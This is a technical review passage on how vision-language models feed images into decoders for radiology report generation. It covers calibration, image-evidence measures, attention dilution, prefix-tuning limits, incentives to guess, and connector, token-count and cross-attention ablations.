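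Catching more effusions requires a different decision rule. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the decoder should report any effusion with a probability above 0.25. *CLASP* (2026), which writes pathology reports from tissue slides, chooses its findings before writing, using a rule that maximizes the expected F1 score. Its reports contain 5.7 findings on average, compared with 3.9 in the reference reports, because the rule allows false positives in order to recover rare findings.

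If 5% of films show an effusion, a decoder that does not use the film and always gives a probability of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, even though it gives 0.05 when the fluid is obvious. Perfect calibration therefore does not show that a decoder uses the film.

Researchers estimate the image evidence by running the decoder with and without the image. *BTS* (Shin, 2026) subtracts the log-probability without the image from the log-probability with it and calls the difference pointwise mutual information. For "no effusion" in the example, the difference is −0.37, so the image made the statement less probable, though it still ranks first. On yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs, this measure separated LLaVA-1.5's wrong answers from its right ones with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian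 Gain* (2026) uses the same difference for questions about medical images and treats a value near zero as a sign that the model relied on its prior, although an uninformative film also gives a value near zero.

The subtraction is also an approximation. *Residual Decoding* (2026) explains that the true prior is an average over all possible images. Shin warns that the output with no image is only a substitute for that average. A report generator that was always given an image in training may behave oddly without one.

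*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested whether real models combine the two terms in this way. The study gave eleven models images that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on the shoulder instead of a parrot, and used blur and noise to make the images less clear. On ten of the eleven models, clearer images and weaker priors both favoured the answer that matched the image. The two effects added up in log-odds, with no detectable interaction. Together they explained only 3 to 10% of the variation (deviance) in held-out cases, so they describe a tendency but predict individual errors poorly.

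The formula holds for any consistent set of probabilities. Whether the omission can be read as reasonable depends on calibration, which researchers have to check for each system. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) found that a medical model's stated confidence was far too high before further training, although stated confidence is not the same as token probability.

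### What next-token loss rewards

Information theory puts a ceiling on how far reading the image can lower the loss. Averaged over films, the most that an ideal predictor can save by using the image is

I(y; v | h) = H(y | h) − H(y | v, h) ≤ H(y | h)

where H is entropy, the expected loss of the best possible prediction. For two equally likely continuations, H(y | h) is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 it is 0.20, and with 0.98 and 0.02 it is 0.10. So where the text alone predicts "no pneumothorax" with 98% confidence, reading every film perfectly would lower the average loss by at most 0.10. A film that does show a pneumothorax produces a large loss, −log 0.02 = 3.9, but only one film in fifty does so.

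*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) measured how much the image helps predict each token in LLaVA-1.5's training data. The image barely helped with function words and helped most with words for colours, spatial relations and physical states. *NoLan* (2026), a paper on reducing false mentions of objects, treats low mutual information between image and answer as hallucination. That definition fits radiology badly because "no pneumothorax" can almost be predicted without the film and is usually true.

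A falling loss is weak evidence that a model is learning to read images. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained a small decoder on image patches with no separate encoder. Its loss on document images fell by 0.83 nats between 1 billion and 40 billion training tokens, but replacing the image with a plain grey one never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from predicting text better.

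The loss also doesn't weight tokens by clinical importance. *Graph-Supervised Hierarchical Clinical Alignment for Radiology Report Generation with Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train report generators to predict individual tokens, though a report's accuracy depends on whether each finding is correct. The "no" in "no effusion" counts as one token among perhaps a hundred.

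The ceiling limits how much an ideal predictor could improve its predictions by using the image. Only experiments can show how much of that improvement a trained decoder achieves.

### How an early false statement affects later ones

Once the decoder has written "no effusion", those words are part of h for the rest of the report. Suppose the next statement is about the costophrenic angle, the corner between the ribs and the diaphragm, which looks blunted when fluid collects there. Suppose also that the prior for "blunted" is 0.60 after "small effusion" and 0.02 after "no effusion", and that the evidence in the film multiplies the odds of "blunted" by ten in both cases. The posterior is then 0.94 after "small effusion" and 0.17 after "no effusion", so the same film leads to opposite statements.

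During training, the radiologist wrote h, so "no effusion" in h is good evidence about the film. In use, the decoder writes h, but the learned weights make it rely on its own words as much as it relied on the radiologist's. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists this mismatch, known as exposure bias, among the causes of hallucination that earlier studies proposed, along with "snowballing", in which one error leads to more.

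Errors need not build up in this way, because strong evidence can outweigh a false start, and an early true statement helps later ones by the same mechanism. The example also assumes that the image evidence is equally strong after either opening. Researchers can measure the effect by changing an early sentence, keeping the film the same and comparing what follows. Attention offers only indirect evidence. In *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction* (2026), a model attended less to the image and more to its own text once its output had broken down, but its attention to the image had already been declining as the output grew longer.

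### How the visual share of attention falls as the text grows

Softmax weights add up to 1, so more weight on text positions means less on visual ones. If all scores are equal, each position receives the same weight. With 576 visual tokens and t text positions (the prompt plus the report so far), the visual share is then 576/(576 + t).

| Text positions | Visual share |
|---|---|
| 50 | 92% |
| 200 | 74% |
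| 576 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 22% |

*LaPA²* (2025), a paper on controlling long texts, derives the same ratio for any fixed prefix and calls the decline attention dilution. The decline is modest for a 150-token findings section after a 50-token prompt, from 92% to 74%.

Trained attention need not follow this table, because queries and keys are trained to make scores unequal, and unequal scores can affect the visual share far more than text length does. If every text score is 3 higher than every visual score, each text position gets e³, or about 20, times the weight of each visual position. The visual share then starts at 36% and falls to 13%. If the visual scores are 3 higher instead, the visual share is still 98% at 200 text positions.

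*Persistent Visual Memory* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the equal-score assumption with two limits. Let β be the number of visual tokens times the exponential of their highest possible score, and let μ be a lower bound on the average exponential of the text scores. After t text positions, the visual share is at most β/(β + μt), which eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t. This bound can be very loose for a short report. With 576 visual tokens, a maximum score of 5 and μ = 1, it allows a visual share of up to 99.8% at 200 text positions.

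Measured attention to the image falls in many models, but not in the way equal scores predict. In *IKOD* (2025), the model with only 32 visual tokens had the smallest relative fall, although the formula predicts the steepest. A lower share of attention also doesn't prove that image information has been lost, because text positions can take in that information in earlier layers, and later attention to those positions counts as attention to text. *Breaking the Illusion* (2026) therefore interprets falling attention as less direct grounding, not as certain loss. Testing whether the fall causes false statements requires experiments that change the attention and keep the image the same.

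### The limits of prefix-tuning

A theorem limits what prefix-tuning, the forerunner of visual prefixes, can do. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, consider a frozen language model with one trained prefix vector s at position 0. The prefix leaves the scores between the content tokens unchanged and only adds a term to the softmax denominator. If Aᵢⱼ is the attention from token i to token j without the prefix, and αᵢ is the weight that token i now gives to the prefix, the new attention is

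A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − αᵢ)Aᵢⱼ

Without a prefix, the attention weights for updating "effusion" in "no pleural effusion" were 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. A prefix that takes half the attention halves them to 0.335, 0.045 and 0.12, so their ratios stay the same. If αᵢ is the prefix's share of the attention, the layer's output becomes (1 − αᵢ)tᵢ + αᵢW_V s, a mixture of the old output tᵢ and the constant vector W_V s.

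The researchers tested the consequences on small transformers. One had been trained to sort digits in ascending order, with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix-tuning reached 0%. When another model had been trained on a random mix of four tasks, a prefix could select any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. A prefix could also combine two skills learned in training, but it failed on a counting task that needed new attention patterns. These results suggest that a fixed prefix can bring out skills the model already has but cannot teach it fundamentally new ones.

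Only part of this result carries over when the prefix depends on the image. In the decoder's first layer, the visual tokens still cannot change the ratios of attention among the words. But the constant vector W_V s becomes a weighted sum of W_V pⱼ over the visual tokens pⱼ. This sum varies with the film and the attending word, and it brings image information into the text positions, so the theorem does not limit the decoder's ability to describe different films differently.

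The restriction on attention also weakens with depth. After the first layer, the word vectors contain image information, which changes their queries and keys in the next layer. Petrov and colleagues derive this effect themselves, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise limits the result to a single layer. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes changed attention patterns substantially in experiments with large language models.

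A frozen decoder still imposes one limit, because the connector has to express the image in a form that the decoder's existing attention patterns can process. ClipCap's transformer connector takes a learned constant as input along with the image features, and Mokady and colleagues suggest that the constant helps adapt the frozen decoder to captioning. The theorem permits this kind of task selection. But comparing the two lungs might need attention patterns that a text-only decoder never learned.

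In the other direction, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a one-layer attention network with random weights can, given the right prefix, approximate any function in a broad class of reasonably smooth functions. They calculate a separate prefix for each function, whereas a connector must learn to produce useful prefixes for new films. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) cautions that such proofs do not show that training would find the prefix.

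The theorem's main assumption is that the matrices that produce the attention scores stay fixed, and fine-tuning the decoder changes them. The theorem therefore applies to Frozen and to the version of ClipCap with a frozen decoder, but not to LLaVA-1.5 or MAIRA-1. Even for frozen decoders, the failures were observed on toy tasks, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far they extend to large models.

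### What the connector cannot restore

Let z be a fact about the patient, such as whether the tip of a feeding tube is too high. The encoder computes its vectors F from the image v, and the connector computes the visual prefix P from F. The data-processing inequality states that each step can preserve or lose information about z but never add any:

I(z; P) ≤ I(z; F) ≤ I(z; v)

If resizing blurs the tube tip beyond recognition, connector training cannot recover its position. The prefix is then equally probable whether the tube is placed well or badly, so the image evidence is zero and even an ideal decoder has to rely on its language prior.

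The inequality allows for a connector that loses no information. A single matrix that turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096 can give every input a different output, so the original could in principle be recovered. How much information trained connectors lose has to be measured with probing experiments.

The inequality also doesn't cover how easily a decoder can use the information. Raw pixels contain at least as much information as any encoder output computed from them. Yet when Ge and colleagues measured accuracy on the digits in answers about documents, adding the image raised it from 62% to 90% with a pretrained encoder and by only 2 to 3 points without one. In a shorter run, an untrained copy of the encoder did not provide the benefit. An encoder can therefore discard information and still make the rest much easier for the decoder to use.

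The argument assumes that the image reaches the decoder only through P. Text can still supply information about z, since an indication such as "check tube position" changes the odds.

### Incentives to guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models produce plausible falsehoods because both training and scoring reward guessing. Their argument about training compares writing with classification. Any model that writes text can also judge it, by accepting statements to which it gives a high enough probability. If the model often misjudges in this way, it must also generate errors:

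error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the largest ratio, over all prompts, of the number of valid answers to the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures miscalibration at one threshold. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because otherwise rescaling the probabilities would lower the loss. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the bound implies that if 20% of them appear only once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The argument extends an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A model can avoid these errors by often answering "I don't know", but it would then no longer match the distribution of its training text.

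Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error, so that answering raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds t. In the effusion example, "no effusion" has an expected score of 0.66 under ordinary scoring. With a target of 0.9, an error loses 9 points, the expected score drops to about −2.4, and the better answer is that an effusion cannot be excluded.

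The argument applies only partly to X-ray reports. An effusion is not an arbitrary fact like a birthday, because the film provides evidence about it. For a two-way choice such as "effusion" or "no effusion", |V|/|E| is 1 and the general bound gives no useful lower limit on the error rate. A separate theorem for that case shows that the error rate is at least the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same type could achieve. That rate could be low for a large effusion and high for a blurred tube tip.

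The researchers acknowledge further limits. Their framework counts a long answer with one false statement as an error, just like an answer with ten. It also excludes cases where the correct answer depends on context missing from the prompt, such as an earlier film. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, although the researchers expect such errors to make the problem worse.

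The scoring argument also applies less directly to a system like MAIRA-1, whose developers trained it to imitate reports, not to score well on a test. Scores could still influence such a system when developers choose which version to keep. To test the argument directly, researchers could train or select otherwise identical report generators with and without a penalty for confident errors, then compare their unsupported findings and omissions.

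## Training experiments comparing ways to feed the image in

An ablation tests a design choice by training two systems that differ only in that choice and comparing their scores. Developers have run ablations on almost every part of the path from image to decoder: the connector, the number of visual tokens, the decoder layers that receive image features, and whether to use a prefix at all. Nearly all of these experiments used photographs, charts and documents instead of X-rays. The designs' scores differ most on tasks that depend on small details, such as reading the fine print in an infographic. Only a minority of the experiments measured hallucination or grounding.

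### Learned queries and merged patches

LLaVA-1.5 and MAIRA-1 convert each patch vector into one visual token, which keeps a separate token for every grid position but makes the prefix long. Doubling the image's height and width quadruples the prefix length. Other connectors produce a shorter prefix.

One type of connector uses K learned query vectors, which are the same for every image. The patch vectors supply the keys and values, and each query produces a weighted average over the whole image. The decoder therefore receives K visual tokens, whatever the image size. The perceiver resampler, which *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) describes as an attention bottleneck, repeats this step over several layers. The Q-Former is a small transformer in which the queries also attend to each other. BLIP-2, an early system that used the Q-Former, kept both the encoder and the decoder frozen and used only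 32 visual tokens.

If MAIRA-1 compressed its 1,369 patches into 32 tokens, each token would summarize about 43 patches on average. Nothing ties a query to a particular part of the film, so the connector would have to learn from the reports alone how to pass on the position of a tube tip.

Merging patches keeps the layout of the image. The models in Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) join the vectors of each 2 × 2 block of patches end to end, and a two-layer network turns the result into one token. This would reduce LLaVA-1.5's 24 × 24 grid to 12 × 12 = 144 tokens. Four CLIP vectors of 1,024 numbers each make 4,096 numbers, the length of a Vicuna word vector, so a merged token would have room for all four vectors.

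| System | Connector | Visual tokens per image |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | learned queries | 32 |
| Qwen-VL (a predecessor of Qwen3-VL) | learned queries | 256 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | one token per patch | 576 |
| MAIRA-1 | one token per patch | 1,369 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 × 2 merging | a quarter of the patches, so it varies with image size |

### Connector type, token number and resolution

*LLaVA-UHD v4* (Fang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares learned-query and merging connectors trained with the same encoder, decoder, data and number of visual tokens. It reports each connector's average score over eight tests of general knowledge, mathematics, reading and hallucination.

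| Patches per visual token | Training examples | Learned queries | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 million | 65.5 | 69.1 |
| 4 | 8 million | 64.8 | 71.7 |
| 16 | 4 million | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| 16 | 8 million | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| 16 | 16 million | 70.4 | 70.8 |

Merging did better than learned queries in every row. With 8 million examples, using four times as many tokens raised merging's score by 2.9 points but lowered the learned queries' score by 2.9. Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to merging having the spatial layout built in, whereas learned queries must learn it during training. The gap was only 0.4 points in the row with the most data, which fits this explanation. *DeepStack* (2024) reports that an earlier study, MM1, found no significant differences between connectors. That result may have the same explanation.

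Using few visual tokens hurts performance much more on some tasks than on others. In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-weight decoder with all the visual tokens and with a Q-Former that reduced them to 128 or 32.

| Visual tokens | Charts and documents | Text in photographs | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1,156 | 74.2 | 74.5 | 60.6 |
| 128 | 62.7 | 70.8 | 57.8 |
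| 32 | 56.0 | 67.0 | 56.9 |

Cutting the tokens to 32 lowered scores by 3.7 points on general questions and 18.2 points on charts and documents, so testing only general questions would miss most of the loss. Finding a tube tip is probably more like reading small print than naming the subject of a photograph. But more tokens are not always better, as Ilse and colleagues found with their X-ray encoders.

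Fang and colleagues compared encoding a large image in one pass with cutting it into slices, encoding each slice separately and adding a small version of the whole image. Slicing scored 0.5 to 1.7 points higher on average with the same number of visual tokens, and 3.6 to 5.5 points higher on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. Allowing four times as many slices raised the average only from 70.6 to 71.0, and whole-image encoding did not benefit from the extra resolution. Most of the eight tests probably don't depend on such fine detail.

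A fixed grid also uses as many tokens for empty background as for the parts that matter. *RVLM* (Khosla, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead groups patches by appearance. A classical algorithm that needs no training joins neighbouring pixels of similar colour into regions. The connector then turns each region into one token, splitting any region of more than 16 patches. The model averaged 83.4 over 35 tasks with 773 tokens, compared with 82.8 and 985 tokens for an identically trained model that uses fixed windows. The advantage grew with image size, reaching 5.3 points with about half the tokens at the highest resolution tested.

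The region model was worse at reading small text. It scored 4.9 points lower on questions about infographics because the algorithm sometimes merged thin letters into the surrounding region. A faint pneumothorax line between two similar greys might disappear in the same way, but the experiments did not include X-rays. On pathology images, which neither model had been trained on, the region model performed about as well as the other model while using half as many tokens.

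Khosla and colleagues also shortened the fixed-window model's prefix after training, using published methods that delete or merge tokens. When these methods left as many tokens per image as the region model uses, they did nearly as well as that model on questions about images but much worse on pointing to objects, outlining them and estimating depth. A system can therefore keep a good question-answering score after losing much of the information about where things are.

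### Question-aware compression of CT scans

A CT scan is a stack of cross-sectional images, so it produces far more patch vectors than a single X-ray. *μ² Tokenizer* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses the question to help compress these vectors, so the compressed tokens can reflect what was asked, unlike MAIRA-1's visual tokens.

The software first resizes the scan to eight blocks of 32 slices, each 256 × 256 pixels, and a three-dimensional vision transformer encodes each block. The connector then forms 1,024 "soft" tokens. For each one, it computes a softmax weight for every visual token in the scan and takes the weighted sum:

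sᵣ = ∑ᵢ αᵢ⁽ʳ⁾vᵢ, with α⁽ʳ⁾ = softmax(Vwᵣ)

Here V stacks the visual tokens vᵢ as rows, and wᵣ is a learned vector. Li and colleagues started from a method that kept only the highest-scoring tokens, so the rest received no training signal. The connector next averages neighbouring soft tokens at three scales, and attention layers combine the result with the words of the question.

The researchers scored whole reports with GREEN, a language model that compares a generated report with the radiologist's and identifies matching findings and clinically significant errors. On AMOS-MM, a collection of 2,088 scans, the score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.204 with the original connector to 0.339 with all the changes. Soft selection alone raised it to 0.299, the largest gain from any single change. Every version used the question, so the experiment does not show whether using it helped.

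Using the question to select image information might not help much with full reports. If the question is about a kidney stone, the connector can safely discard most of the information about the chest, but a request for a complete report provides little basis for favoring one organ over another.

A further round of training, which taught the model to prefer reports with high GREEN scores, raised its GREEN score from 0.339 to 0.400. GREEN is therefore not an independent test of the improvement. Still, it penalizes false findings, which makes this the only ablation here that measures errors in complete radiology reports.

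### Adding image features at deeper decoder layers

A standard visual prefix enters the decoder only at its input. Qwen3-VL also adds image features further in. It takes features from three depths of the vision encoder, converts each set with its own merging connector and adds the results to the vectors at the image positions in the first three decoder layers:

hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ ← hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + mₗ(uᵢ⁽ˡ⁾), for l = 1, 2, 3

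where hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the decoder's vector at image position i in layer l, uᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the set of features from the matching encoder depth and mₗ is the connector for that depth. The prefix stays the same length. Earlier encoder layers may keep fine detail that the final layer has lost, so the extra routes could supply evidence that would otherwise be missing. *QwenVLConnector* (2026), a medical model, has the same aim but combines features from different encoder depths inside the connector, before they reach the decoder.

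The technique comes from *DeepStack*, which used it to add features from a higher-resolution copy of the image. This raised the average score over seven tests from 49.1 to 51.1. Adding the ordinary visual tokens again at the deeper layers left the average at 49.1, so the benefit came from the extra detail. Placing all the high-resolution tokens in the prefix gave almost the same average, 51.0, but required 2,880 positions instead of 576. The long prefix scored higher on documents, 43.3 against 38.7.

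The same study varied the layer at which visual tokens first enter a 32-layer decoder. Scores changed little when the tokens entered before the eighth layer, but dropped sharply when they entered past the middle of the decoder. This shows where a model can learn to take in an image, but not which layers determine a particular answer in an already trained model.

Two later ablations gave different results for deeper injection. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, deeper injection raised the average over 11 tests from 74.7 to 76.0, with some of the largest gains on infographics (71.9 to 74.2) and text reading (81.0 to 83.6 on OCRBench). The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, found that it sped up convergence but brought no meaningful gain on benchmarks; the ten scores in its table average 42.8 both with and without the technique. StepFun left it out of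 the final model because of the computation it required.

The results differ less than the conclusions suggest. OCRBench also rose in StepFun's experiment, from 69.3 to 71.2. The largest drop, from 31.3 to 26.0, was on MMVP, which uses pairs of images that look different to people but similar to CLIP. MMVP has only 150 pairs, so that drop amounts to eight pairs. Deeper injection seems to help with reading text, but there is little evidence that it helps with much else. The systems also differ in other ways. For example, StepFun's connector compresses 16 patches into each token, while Qwen3-VL's compresses four.

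### Language-aligned encoders and DINOv3

StepFun also compared two encoders of 300 million weights each: DINOv3, trained on images alone, and PE-lang, a version of Meta's Perception Encoder already aligned with a language model. The model trained with DINOv3 converged more slowly and averaged 39.7 over ten tests, against 42.0 with PE-lang. More than half of that difference came from OCRBench, where the scores were 57.6 with DINOv3 and 70.1 with PE-lang. DINOv3 was slightly ahead on two of the other tests.

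StepFun concludes that efficient training requires language alignment. That may be true for systems that have to read text, but X-rays contain very little text. In Ilse and colleagues' X-ray experiments, neither RAD-DINO nor the caption-trained encoder was better at everything.

Being good at matching images with text does not guarantee a good visual prefix either. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) trained only the connector between a frozen encoder and a frozen decoder, so that differences in the scores would reflect the encoder's features. Of the three encoders compared, SigLIP was the best at classifying images from text labels without further training, but it gave the worst results when its patch vectors went to a decoder.

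Some developers use both types of encoder. *CoME-VL* (Deria, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) added DINOv3 to a system based on SigLIP 2. Its accuracy was 87.8% on counting and 57.2% on charts, compared with 83.3% and 52.4% for Molmo, a similar model with one encoder. The new system also combines features from many encoder layers, so DINOv3 may not account for all of the improvement.

### Cross-attention instead of a prefix

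Flamingo, a 2022 system from DeepMind, popularized a design in which the image takes up no positions in the text sequence. Between the layers of a frozen decoder, its developers inserted cross-attention layers. The text positions supply the queries and the image features supply the keys and values. A learned gate α controls how much of the result enters the text vector x:

x ← x + tanh(α) · CrossAttention(x, image)

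A gated feed-forward layer follows each cross-attention layer. Training starts with α = 0, and since tanh(0) = 0, the new layers initially don't change the decoder's output. Training then increases the image's contribution where that makes the text easier to predict.

Böhle and colleagues identify five differences between cross-attention and a visual prefix:

| | Cross-attention | Visual prefix |
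|---|---|---|
| Weights | separate weights for reading the image | the same weights for image and text |
| Softmax | image and text have separate ones | image and text share one |
| Attention layers | additional ones | no additional ones |
| Image vectors | do not change inside the decoder | every decoder layer updates them |
| Earlier images | text attends only to the latest image | all images remain available |

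Because a cross-attention layer uses a separate softmax for the image, its weights on the image always add up to 1, and a longer report does not dilute them. What the decoder computes from the text can still outweigh the layer's output. Böhle and colleagues did not test whether the separate softmax reduces hallucination late in a long text.

One study trained both designs under the same conditions, starting from a text-only decoder with 2 billion weights. The cross-attention models scored about 1.5% lower on average. They trailed most clearly on charts (75.9 against 80.0) and infographics (51.8 against 55.3), but were slightly ahead on diagrams (66.2 against 64.6) and GQA (54.3 against 54.0). Earlier cross-attention systems had lagged much further behind, so older data and training methods probably explain much of that earlier gap.

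Some of the remaining gap may come from leaving the image vectors unchanged. In a smaller experiment, Böhle and colleagues passed these vectors through the decoder's feed-forward layers. The score on charts and documents rose from 55.7 to 58.1, but the score on general questions fell from 44.1 to 43.2. In a separate measurement, these updates raised training memory from 32.9 to 57.8 gigabytes. The gain on charts and documents is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that a prefix model does worse when its visual tokens cannot attend to other positions inside the decoder.

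Böhle and colleagues also converted an already trained prefix model, Qwen2.5-VL, to cross-attention by training the new layers and the last four blocks of the encoder. Scores fell by 6.8% on average, and the infographic score fell from 75.1 to 57.4. The decoder had learned to use a prefix and stayed frozen during the conversion, so the drop reflects the limited retraining more than a limit of cross-attention.

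The main advantage of cross-attention is that it uses less memory and runs faster when images keep arriving. In a simulation of live video captioning with five tokens of text per frame, the cross-attention model used 6.1 gigabytes of memory and processed 6.8 frames per second. The prefix model used 29.5 gigabytes and processed 1.2 frames per second, because every frame added visual tokens to its key-value cache. This advantage matters much less for a report on a single image.

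The saving also depends on discarding earlier images. Böhle and colleagues' video model keeps a compressed record of each frame in the vector of a marker token that follows it. It scored 56.9 on a test of video understanding, compared with 59.0 when the text could attend to every frame directly. Writing "the effusion has grown" may require close comparison with the previous film, so a report generator based on cross-attention should probably keep both films available.

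### Decoders adapted to images

Kim and colleagues kept the visual prefix and changed how the decoder processes it. Their design, LLaViT, gives the visual tokens their own query, key and value matrices in every layer, initialized as copies of the text matrices. It also removes the causal mask among the visual tokens, so the top-left patch can attend to the bottom-right one. The connector receives features from three depths of the CLIP encoder instead of one.

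With the same training data, LLaViT did better than the LLaVA-1.5 design at every decoder size tested:

| Test | 3 billion weights: original | LLaViT | 7 billion weights: original | LLaViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 24.0 | 38.7 | 31.3 | 41.7 |
| Charts and text reading (5 tests) | 27.4 | 32.2 | 31.8 | 35.7 |
| General questions (8 tests) | 65.9 | 67.2 | 68.5 | 71.2 |

With the smaller decoder, much of the improvement came from the separate matrices, which alone raised MMVP from 24.0 to 34.0. Adding two-way attention brought it to 36.6. Two-way attention made no difference to MMVP with the larger decoder, but it added 1.4 points on charts and text reading with both decoders. The causal mask within the image therefore seems to do some harm, but not much.

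These results help show whether evidence is missing or unused. The separate matrices and two-way attention don't change what the encoder supplies, so if they raise the score, the original decoder was making poor use of information the encoder had already extracted. But the retrained connector may also have passed on more of that information, so the experiment doesn't show that the decoder was solely at fault. LLaViT also has 5 to 12% more weights, but size is unlikely to be the main reason for its results. The 7-billion-weight version averaged 50.7 on MMVP and a test with everyday photographs, while an original design with 14 billion weights averaged 46.3.

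Encoder-free models leave all the visual processing to the decoder. A patch of 14 × 14 colour pixels contains 588 numbers, and a single learned matrix can convert these into a vector the size of a word vector. In Ge, Li and Qiu's recent small model of this kind, the decoder received all the information in the image, apart from any lost in resizing, but benefited far less from the image than a version with a pretrained encoder did.

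Evidence can therefore reach the decoder in a form it has not learned to use. A decoder trained on far more images might learn to use it. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) studies this possibility using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and amount of training.

### Hallucination and grounding scores

The ablations of deeper injection in the Qwen3-VL and STEP3-VL-10B reports contain no dedicated test of hallucination or grounding, and neither does StepFun's comparison of encoders. Böhle and colleagues measured question answering and captioning. Fang and colleagues' connector comparison includes a hallucination test only as one part of an eight-test average. A few of the other experiments give separate scores:

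| Change to the design | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slices instead of the whole image, 4 million examples | HallusionBench | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| The same, 8 million examples | HallusionBench | 49.3 | 56.3 |
| High-resolution features at deeper layers | POPE | 85.5 | 86.4 |
| LLaViT, 3 billion weights | POPE | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| LLaViT, 7 billion weights | POPE | 87.1 | 86.3 |
| Regions instead of fixed windows | pointing, average of 6 tests | 66.7 | 67.1 |
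| DINOv3 added to SigLIP 2 | pointing, within 5 pixels | 68.9 | 75.9 |

HallusionBench consists of yes-or-no questions, some of them about images edited to contradict common knowledge. The two slicing results in the table are for four patches per token. With 16 patches per token, the gains from slicing were 2.8 and 4.2 points. Slicing consistently helped, but the gains vary too much to predict the benefit for another system.

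*DeepStack* interprets its POPE result as evidence that richer visual detail reduces hallucination. But the gain was only 0.9 points, and some of LLaViT's results on the same test improved while others worsened. LLaViT's much higher MMVP scores show that it distinguished similar images better, but this barely affected its answers about whether an object was present. The remaining POPE errors may come from the language prior, or POPE's questions about common objects may be too coarse to reveal better perception of fine detail. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

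The pointing tests measure whether a model can locate something named in the prompt. Khosla and colleagues' model selects a region, then a patch within it, then a spot within the patch. The later steps can use the encoder's original patch features. When they replaced patch tokens with region tokens without adapting this procedure, the model scored 10.0 on one pointing test, compared with 84.4 for the patch model and 86.6 for the finished design. The pointing score therefore depends partly on selection steps that the model does not use when it writes text. A report generator with the same design could mark the right place on a film and still write a finding that did not depend on that place.

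## Probing experiments on what visual tokens contain

Probing experiments examine visual tokens directly to see whether they contain evidence such as the position of a feeding tube. Researchers compare the tokens with the encoder's output, translate them into words, or train small classifiers to detect a particular fact in them. They usually do this without changing the model.

### How connectors rearrange image vectors

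*Lost in Embeddings* measures how much a connector changes which images resemble each other. For an image x, the researchers find the k most similar images in a collection, first using the encoder's vectors and then using the connector's output. The neighbour-overlap ratio is the share of images that appear in both lists:

R(x, k) = |N_before(x, k) ∩ N_after(x, k)| / k

If k is 3 and two images appear in both lists, the ratio is 0.67. In LLaVA and in Idefics2, which has a learned-query connector, about 40 to 60% of the neighbours changed. In Qwen2.5-VL, which merges 2 × 2 blocks of patches, almost 90% changed.

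To test whether these changes do harm, the researchers searched photographs of 200 bird species for birds of the same species. Recall here is the percentage of searches whose top result was correct.

| Model | Neighbour overlap (k = 100) | Recall before connector | Recall after connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.40 | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Idefics2 | 0.39 | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.08 | 4.2% | 10.7% |

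Qwen2.5-VL's connector changed the most neighbours and made the search more than twice as accurate. It must have made species information already in the encoder's vectors easier to find by measuring distances, because by the data-processing inequality it cannot add such information. The researchers suspect this happened because Qwen's developers kept training the encoder together with the rest of the model, whereas LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen.

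A connector can change an image's nearest neighbours without losing any information. Suppose image A has the vector (0, 0), B has (1, 0) and C has (0, 2), so A's nearest neighbour is B. A connector that triples the first number moves B to (3, 0), and C becomes the nearest. A's overlap ratio for k = 1 is 0, but dividing the first number by three recovers every original vector.

The study's other test trains a second network to undo the connector by predicting the encoder's original patch vectors from the visual tokens. The squared error at each patch shows where recovery is difficult. On COCO photographs, the average error was 0.09 for LLaVA, 0.80 for Idefics2 and 1.07 for Qwen2.5-VL. Idefics2's connector turns 576 vectors of 1,152 numbers into 64 vectors of 4,096, which is 60% fewer numbers, so some real loss of information is plausible.

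High reconstruction errors sometimes coincided with wrong answers. Asked for the fifth number in a photograph, LLaVA answered "18" instead of "8", and patches showing the 8 were among the ten with the highest error. Across a set of photographs taken by blind people, LLaVA was less accurate when the patches containing the answer had high error. But small or blurred digits may be hard both to reconstruct and to read, so this correlation does not show that the connector caused the mistakes. The researchers found no clear correlation for Qwen2.5-VL.

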